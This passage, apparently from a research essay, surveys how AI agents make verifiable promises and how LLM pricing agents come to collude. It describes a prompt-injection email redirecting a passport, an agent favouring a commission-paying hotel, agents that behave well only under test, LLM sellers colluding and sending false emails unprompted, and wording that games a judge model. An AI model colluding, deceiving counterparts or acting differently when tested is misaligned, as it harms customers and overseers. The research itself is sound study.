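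Liability gives the firm a reason to choose and supervise its agent carefully, and it can also cover misconduct that nobody thought to address in code. But it doesn't verify anything about the agent beforehand, and it depends on knowing which firm to sue and whether that firm had authorised the promise. It is also a weak deterrent against small breaches. If recovering an unpaid 7 would cost the supplier 50 in legal fees that it can't reclaim, the buyer's firm can safely assume that the supplier won't sue. Ciliberto and colleagues also point out that compensation can't undo every harm.

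### A proof with every action

Ciliberto and colleagues propose a system that checks an agent's actions against a contract before carrying them out, so no one has to predict the agent's choices. The parties write their terms in a formal language and run the agent inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. The agent can act on anything the contract covers only through a fixed set of tools, such as one for making bookings. Each time it tries to use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will comply with the terms. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

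The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove. Let *C* be the contract's terms, and let *D* describe every state that an action with input *i*, starting from state *s*, could lead to. The central requirement is that

for every state *s′*, if *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds, then *C*(*s′*) holds.

The agent may not see the whole current state, so its proof must also cover every starting state consistent with what it can see. Suppose a travel agent has a budget of 2,000 euros, has already committed 900 and wants a room for 1,080 plus fees of up to 30. The total could reach 2,010 euros, so no valid proof exists and the booking can't go through.

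In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may spend up to 2,000 euros, must choose hotels rated at least 7, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro fee. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the Airlock blocks the booking. An attacker then emails the agent an instruction to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the attack. Once the agent proves that the rooms are booked and the visa granted, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family.

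The family can use remote attestation to check that the Airlock is running its published software. This is much easier than checking a language model, because people can inspect the software and the small proof checker it relies on. The family still has to trust the descriptions of the tools. If a booking service charges more than its description allows, a correct proof won't protect the budget.

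The terms can also be wrong. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. Where a formula can't express a term, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties can appoint a particular model with a fixed prompt to judge it, but someone could word a hotel description to get a favourable judgment. The Airlock also can't make an agent finish the job. An agent that can't find a proof does nothing, and the family gets its fee back at the deadline but has no holiday booked. Ciliberto and colleagues used a computer to check their theorems, but they leave open whether agents could find the proofs they need quickly and cheaply enough in practice.

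### Agents that read each other's code

If both agents are programs, each could read the other's code before acting. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this makes cooperation possible even when the agents interact only once. In his model, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code as input and chooses an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by replacing only its own program.

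His example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the buyer and supplier's payoffs, the firms face this choice:

| | Supplier submits the matching program | Supplier submits "always defect" |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer submits the matching program** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Buyer submits "always defect"** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both submit the matching program, each gets 2. A firm that switches to any other program makes its counterpart defect, so it can get at most 1. The firms don't need a future meeting, a penalty or an outside enforcer, but something must ensure that the code each program reads is the code that runs. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does with the mediator described earlier.

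The matching program is brittle. If the supplier's programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Agents for different firms would almost never match, because their prompts contain different instructions and prices. To use this method, the firms would have to agree on an identical piece of code to make the final choice, and firms that can agree on that could sign a contract instead.

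One repair is to use proof instead of matching. A program known as DupocBot looks for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Critch, Dennis and Russell, shows that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate, and the programs find that proof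 and cooperate.

DupocBot doesn't require identical code, and no program can exploit it, but reading code can still lead to surprises. CupodBot does the reverse, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two programs related in this way always take opposite actions when they meet. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects. With the buyer and supplier's payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0, although each would cooperate with a copy of DupocBot or with an unconditional cooperator.

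Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Two such programs simulate each other in turn until one cooperates immediately, and every level above then copies that move. At an ε of 5%, this takes 20 levels on average. A firm that submits "always defect" gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average of 1 + 2ε is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation only if ε is below 1/2. The chance of another level, 1 − ε, therefore plays the same role as δ in a repeated game, with the same threshold of 1/2. With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

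### Can language models read code well enough?

Real agents are too complicated for most of these proofs, but a language model could read a counterpart's code and estimate what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses models as approximate interpreters in this way.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models read strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model was given the code of 239 programs and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

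For the weekly dilemma, this would be accurate enough if errors were equally common in both directions. Suppose the supplier's agent reads the buyer's program, predicts its action correctly with probability *a*, and cooperates when it predicts cooperation. The buyer's chance of fast delivery is then 2*a* − 1 higher if it submits a program that cooperates instead of one that defects. Fast delivery adds 2 to the buyer's payoff and cooperating subtracts 1, so the cooperative program does at least as well if *a* is at least 75%. But nobody wrote the 239 programs to mislead a language model. A firm that wanted to cheat could try different versions of its code until the supplier's model wrongly predicted that one would cooperate.

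Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the agents wrote programs that then played ten rounds of a game. From the second stage on, an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The programs could read the opponent's current code as they ran, but they did this much less after the first stage. The agents mostly relied on reciprocity, responding to what the opponent had done before rather than to its current code, and in the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple versions of tit-for-tat. The result might be different in a single meeting, where there is no history to respond to.

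In a simulation where higher-scoring types spread, both cooperative and deceptive agents could take over a population and remain stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their own score took over from any starting mix of types. Full access to code therefore didn't reliably favour agents that avoided exploiting others.

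### When a counterpart sees only part of the program

Few firms would publish an agent's full prompt, especially if it contains the highest price they will accept. The supplier's agent might instead test the buyer's agent on a thousand sample invoices. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such checks don't change the possible equilibrium outcomes if each firm can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the firm prefers. In the dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is then mutual defection.

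Testing is unreliable if an agent can tell a test from a real transaction. A buyer's firm could submit a program that pays a thousand sample invoices and ignores the real one. Tests are useful only to the extent that real invoices look just like sample ones, which is difficult to arrange when paying a real invoice moves real money.

Partial information is still useful if it reveals something about how a program behaves. In Duclaux and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could hold in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread.

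### Threats and commitment races

A device that makes promises credible can do the same for threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses, spending the money may gain Alice nothing, so he has reason to think she is bluffing. But if her agent can prove that it will run the advertisements automatically, he has to take the threat seriously. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that some contracts might need extra approval before anyone can use an Airlock to enforce them.

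Whoever commits first also gains an advantage. Schelling argued in the 1950s that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Suppose the buyer's and supplier's agents are negotiating a yearly contract. If neither locks in a demand, they split the gain, 3 each. If only one locks in a high demand, the other does best to accept, so the first gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both lock in high demands, they can't reach a deal, production stops, and each loses 9.

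Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does. If a commitment takes time to verify, both agents may lock in before either learns what the other has done. This is called a commitment race. Faster verification would help, but an agent could still gain by being first. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each locks in one time in six, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.67.

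### Agreements that leave no party worse off

The two firms could try to avoid the race by agreeing on 3 each. But a firm that expects its agent to lock in first and get 5 would refuse, and a firm that doesn't expect this has a reason to pretend it does. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes this as a disagreement about what would happen by default. Binding commitments don't resolve it, because the parties can't agree on which outcome to bind themselves to.

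Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) proposed a way around the problem in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties play a game so that none of them ends up worse off. Because this holds whatever would have happened otherwise, the parties don't have to agree on who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example that uses the payoffs above and adds one more option. The supplier could give the buyer exclusive use of a production line, which is worth 8 to the buyer and leaves the supplier with 0. The supplier's agent would never do this without payment, because accepting ordinary terms always earns it more. Before negotiating, the firms sign a binding contract. Each agent now only announces whether it locks in, and the contract turns the two announcements into real actions and payments.

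| Announcements | Original payoffs | What the contract does | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the buyer's agent locks in | 5, 1 | Supplier gives up the line, buyer pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Only the supplier's agent locks in | 1, 5 | Supplier gives up the line, buyer pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Neither locks in | 3, 3 | Supplier gives up the line, buyer pays 4 | 4, 4 |
| Both lock in | −9, −9 | A lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real standoff and otherwise an even split | −2, −2 on average |

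Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The agents therefore face the same strategic choice as before and should make it the same way. Whatever they choose, at least one firm gains and neither loses. In the equilibrium where the agents choose randomly, the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. The lottery keeps some risk of a real standoff because otherwise locking in would become safe, and both agents would do it more often.

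The method assumes that the agents would play the new game in the same way as the old one, and it requires the contract to be in place before either agent commits itself. The two firms also needed the unused production line to have something extra to share, although Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments alone are enough in some other games. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games (2024)* suggests writing a fallback into the agents' programs instead. If both programs contain it and the agents' demands are incompatible, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both agents.

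An outsider can check the announcements, the production line and the payments afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this kind of check is nearly necessary for any outside enforcement. They contrast it with Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, in which the firms give their agents goals that differ from the firms' own. To trust that method, a counterpart would need to see in some detail how the agent makes decisions.

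Surrogate goals have the same difficulty. Bob could tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on advertisements against him. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, his business is unharmed. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of giving language models such a goal and tested them on 101 threat scenarios. Simply describing the goal in the prompt worked worst. Fine-tuning did much better. So did a three-step method in which the model detects the substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. This method also changed the models' other behaviour least. But Alice has no reason to switch threats unless she believes Bob's agent has the new goal, and the experiments didn't test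 how he could convince her.

### Promises that remain hard to check

Agents can now make verifiable promises about payments, because an escrow can hold the money. They can do the same for access to a file or an account, because the system that controls access can grant it automatically and record it. They can also promise work that someone can check when it arrives, such as software that must pass agreed tests. In each case, the counterpart can check the act and doesn't need to know which model made the promise.

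Effort is harder to verify because a good result may be luck. Suppose the supplier's agent promises to search for the fastest route each week, at a cost of 4. The crate arrives early in 70% of weeks if the agent searches and 50% if it doesn't. As with the inspector, searching is worthwhile only if the payment for early arrival is at least 4/0.2 = 20, but the service is worth only 10 to the buyer. The supplier could put up a deposit to reduce the buyer's average cost, but it would then lose heavily in many weeks when its agent had searched as promised.

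Repeated dealings provide better evidence. A buyer's agent that waits 50 weeks, then ends the relationship if fewer than 30 crates arrived early, will catch about 90% of suppliers that never search and wrongly drop only about 5% of those that always do.

A promise of restraint covers everything the supplier's firm could do, so to verify it the buyer would have to monitor every channel the firm could use. An Airlock can stop one agent from selling the buyer's design to a rival, but the firm might still sell it through another agent or an employee.

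Confidentiality is verifiable mainly when the agent never receives the secret. In the travel example, the agent could have the passport sent to the consulate without being able to read it. But a supplier's agent that plans production from the buyer's sales forecast has to read the forecast, and nobody can later prove that no copy exists. If the agent runs on an outside company's model, that company receives the forecast too.

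The buyer therefore has to rely on what the supplier would lose if the buyer discovered a leak. At a price of 7, the supplier gains 3 from each delivery, so at a δ of 0.8 its future trade is worth 12. If the supplier could sell the forecast to a rival for 5, the threat of losing that trade would deter it only if the buyer had at least a 42% chance of discovering the leak. At a δ of 0.95, future trade is worth 57 and a 9% chance is enough. A buyer that expects a short relationship, or has little chance of discovering a leak, would do better to keep the forecast to itself and order in smaller batches.

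## Cooperation that harms third parties

A supplier that leaks a forecast harms the buyer by breaking a promise. Suppliers can also harm the buyer by cooperating with each other. Suppose a second firm sells the same parts, and each supplier's agent keeps its price high as long as the other does, so the buyer pays more. Both agents are cooperating in the sense used so far, because each gives up the sales it could win with a lower price, and both firms earn more as a result.

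Collusion is cooperation at the expense of people outside the arrangement. Sellers collude explicitly if they exchange messages to agree on prices, and tacitly if each only responds to what the others charge. Explicit collusion is therefore a kind of negotiation, and tacit collusion can be a kind of reciprocity. Good records and long relationships help sellers collude, just as they help a buyer and a supplier cooperate.

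### Two sellers that never exchange a message

Most experiments on pricing agents use a market that Emilio Calvano and colleagues built in 2020 to study Q-learning programs. In the version with two sellers and 100 potential customers, each unit costs the sellers 1. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first seller's sales are

100 × exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) + exp(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1],

where exp(*x*) is *e* to the power *x* and the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, calculates two reference prices for this market. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither seller gains by changing its price alone. A price of about 1.93 maximises their joint profit.

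| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 94 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 73 |
| First charges 1.66, second 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.0 | 84 |

Suppose both sellers charge 1.93, and each would respond to any price cut by charging 1.47 from then on. A seller that cuts to 1.66, its most profitable reply to 1.93, gains about 7.5 in profit that period and loses about 11.4 in every later period. By the formula for permanent retaliation, the cut is unprofitable if δ is at least 7.5/18.9, or about 0.4. The expectation of retaliation then keeps both prices high, even though the agents never exchange a message.

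Cooperation between the two sellers reduces total value, whereas cooperation between the buyer and the supplier increased it. The sellers together gain about 23 per period, while customers lose about 39, counting both the higher price and the purchases they no longer make. The arrangement is harder to sustain with more sellers. With four in the same market, the threshold for δ rises to about 0.56, because a seller that cuts its price takes customers from three rivals instead of one.

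### What pricing agents do

Research on language models in this market begins with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written for itself in the previous period. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, but the prompt didn't suggest colluding or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

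Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompt wordings, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One wording repeated the importance of profit, and total profits came close to the maximum. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were substantially lower than with the first. The GPT-4 agents could already state this fact when asked, so the reminder seems to have changed which considerations guided their pricing. A firm could therefore push its agent towards high prices without intending to. A later version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

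Real competitors are less alike than two copies of GPT-4. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the differences between sellers one at a time, mostly with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long horizon, and a short-sighted agent over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
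|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

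Most of these results fit the theory, because a short-sighted seller has a low δ and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't punish a price cut. Sellers have more room to raise prices when there are more of them, which helps explain why the result for three sellers looks odd. In the example market, the price that maximises joint profit is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four.

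Differences between language models protect less against collusion than differences between kinds of program. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested cheap models from four companies in the four-seller market, running each of 11 combinations 20 times. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%, and DeepSeek's model captured 24%. GPT-5 Nano captured none because its prices drifted so high that the sellers lost too many customers.

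On average, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. The only mixed market that was significantly less collusive had one seller of each kind. Gemini opened with the highest prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when they shared a market, because those two models priced a few cents below it.

How a firm connects a model to the market also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, and where ordinary learning programs usually end up pricing close to cost. Agents could keep prices high when they saw a raw list of past prices, including their rival's, and chose one price per period. They moved towards the competitive level when they instead saw summaries of their own past profits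 and periodically chose a probability for each possible price. An authority that inspected only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

Firms may also tune their agents' instructions for profit. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) reports an experiment in which a second model revised the two sellers' shared instructions after each set of markets. After three revisions, total profit had not changed significantly, but collusion was more stable, with each seller's profit closer to what it would earn under full collusion (*p* = 0.03). The steadier pricing carried over to markets that the second model had not seen. Real rivals would be likely to share instructions only if they bought their agents from the same vendor.

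### Whether anyone retaliates

None of these prices proves that the sellers are reciprocating. Two agents might charge 1.93 because each expects retaliation if it undercuts the other, but they might also each charge roughly twice their cost regardless of what the other does. A seller could find out by cutting its price to 1.66. If its rival ignored the cut, the seller would earn 41.2 in every period instead of only the first. In Lee's experiment, GPT-5 Nano set prices higher than even a cartel would charge, which shows that models can overcharge for reasons unrelated to strategy.

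Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation. Their agents tended to lower prices after the competitor did, and of 239 sentences in the agents' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. In a stronger test, they replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and restarted earlier runs from that point. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that worries about retaliation can raise prices, but not that the rival would have retaliated.

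A seller that lowers its price after a rival does isn't necessarily punishing the rival. When one seller cuts its price, the other's most profitable price falls too, even if it considers only the current period. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), such a seller lowers its price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut, so a response has to be larger than that to count as punishment.

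To test whether agents punish price cuts, Tran and Yu copied a running market, including the agents' histories and notes. In one copy they forced a seller to cut its price for one period, usually by 10%, and compared the rival's response with its behaviour in the undisturbed copy. Of nine agents that were prompted but not trained further, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched the full cut, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have matched 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

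Many of the other agents seemed to follow rules tied to the numbers in the prompt. Multiplying every amount of money by ten shouldn't affect how collusive a market is, but it did in six of seven set-ups with open models. Some of these agents wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

Tran and Yu's clearest demonstration uses two versions of a very small Qwen model, one trained against a tit-for-tat opponent and the other against an opponent that often undercut it. When each played a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, and their price records looked the same. The pairs differed in how they responded to a 10% price cut. In the first pair, neither seller responded, so cutting was profitable. That model had learned not to undercut an opponent that retaliates, but it had not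 learned to retaliate. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut and the seller that cut its price lost money, although this happened in only four of nine training runs.

The test would wrongly classify an agent that punishes only repeated undercutting as harmless. Tran and Yu also didn't test GPT-4, so the agents in the original experiment may really have been reciprocating. Still, a short-sighted model in their study reproduced one piece of the original evidence, the statistical link between a seller's price and its rival's previous price.

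Keppo and colleagues argue that authorities should measure prices because high prices harm customers whatever the cause. They are right about the harm, but the cause affects how long it is likely to last. If no firm retaliates against price cuts, the first to try a lower price will profit and may lead the others to cut their prices too. Firms that do retaliate can discourage such cuts indefinitely.

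### When the sellers can talk

In 2012 the economists Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann published an experiment in which people played competing sellers, with and without the chance to talk. Talking raised profits regardless of the number of sellers, and raised them most in medium-sized markets. Groups that had talked kept colluding after the experimenters stopped allowing it, so reciprocity may be enough to maintain a price once sellers have agreed on it.

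The evidence for language models is less clear. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five GPT-4.1 sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. When sellers could message one another, their reasoning showed more coordination and they asked for higher prices. The average sale price was 90.5 with messages and 87.7 without, but the sellers' total profit was 451 with messages and 613 without, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that sellers sold only about half as many lots when they could message one another, so their higher asking prices may have lost them trades.

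Agents also propose collusion without being told to. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending machines in year-long simulations. The agents were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 told Gemini 3 Pro that several operators were discussing prices, and suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, but false statements of fact were much more common than collusion.

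These experiments suggest that two or three sellers that can see each other's prices may not need to talk to settle on a price. Talking matters more when there are too many sellers to do this silently, at least among people. But it doesn't ensure that anyone will enforce the price. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B agents send messages in a simulated financial market, most messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat and no agent punished a deviation.

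Explicit collusion is easier to detect than tacit collusion. The vending-machine email lists the participants, the products and the prices, and an investigator could find it by searching the firm's records. An investigator using Tran and Yu's method to detect tacit collusion would need a working copy of the agents and a realistic copy of their market. Reading the agents' reasoning can't replace this test, because many of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

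### What competition law can reach

The law makes a similar distinction. Li and colleagues explain that Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibit competitors from agreeing to fix prices, even if they never carry out the agreement. A firm that raises, cuts or matches prices on its own is competing normally.

One practical reason for requiring an agreement is that a court can order two firms to stop discussing prices, but it can't sensibly order a firm to ignore what its rival charges. Competing petrol stations, for example, charge similar prices partly because they face similar costs and can read each other's signs. Parallel prices alone would also be poor evidence, as the two Qwen pairs show.

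For agents of competing sellers, negotiating prices is legally riskier than reciprocity. If one agent proposes a price and another accepts, the agreement could be unlawful even if both break it the next day. Reciprocity over prices is largely beyond the law's reach, although customers may pay just as much. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another case, in which a platform and its sellers each learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents without agreeing on anything.

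The US Department of Justice's case against the rental-pricing company RealPage targeted information sharing between competitors. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients not to publish details of their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat publication as a form of communication. So although letting agents read each other's code can make a supplier's promise to a buyer credible, it would be legally risky between rival suppliers.

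It's also unclear whom to hold responsible when no person intended to collude. A Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues has rejected "the model did it" as a compliance programme. Lee's results suggest that punishing the firm whose agent first raised prices could miss the firms that gained most.

### Remedies and their side effects

Garra compared three remedies in the two-seller market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the wording from Fish and colleagues that had led to higher prices. The index below is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price that maximises joint profit.

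| Remedy | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| A warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller that sets random prices around 1.47 | 1.33 | −0.37 |

Under the damages rule, each agent saw its profit minus φ*X*, where φ is the chance of detection and *X* is the agent's accumulated overcharge. The chance of detection rose with the market's average price. The agents didn't know the formula, but their prices came close to the competitive level. The third seller had a larger effect partly because it took customers, which also lowered the competitive price to 1.38.

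These figures are rough because each version had only seven runs. The damages rule also relied on knowing the exact competitive price, which a real authority would have to estimate from costs and demand that firms have reasons to misstate. None of the three remedies was needed when the agents had Fish and colleagues' other wording, which produced an average price of 1.40 without regulation. However, a regulator can hardly count on firms to choose that wording, since they earned less with it.

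Other experiments also suggest that warnings are weak. Lee describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. In the metal market, Agrawal and colleagues told sellers that an overseer was reading their messages, and the average sale price fell from 90.5 to 86.2. But when the prompt also included a threat from the chief executive to decommission agents with poor margins, the average price was 96.2, almost the same as with the threat alone.

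*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes certifying agents before they may make market decisions. The examination could include forcing a price cut in a copy of a market. But results from one market may not carry over to another, because an agent's behaviour depends on the other sellers and on how its firm presents past prices to it.

The main objection to such remedies is that they could also suppress useful cooperation. Suppose two small shops each want 60 boxes of a product that the wholesaler sells only in orders of 100 or more. Their agents could order together, which would help the shops without raising prices for customers. Li and colleagues treated such proposals as neutral, but a ban on all messages between competitors' agents would prevent them. Hiding past actions would make it harder for sellers to punish price cuts, but a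 supplier's agent that couldn't see past payments also couldn't respond to a late one.

Training agents not to retaliate carries the same risk. An agent that has learned to ignore every price cut might also ignore every unpaid invoice. Garra measured only prices and profits, so those experiments can't show whether a remedy has such effects. The damages rule is safer in this respect because it applies only to what sellers charge their customers. A firm could similarly separate pricing from its other dealings by using one agent to set prices, with no channel to competitors, and another to deal with suppliers and arrange joint orders.
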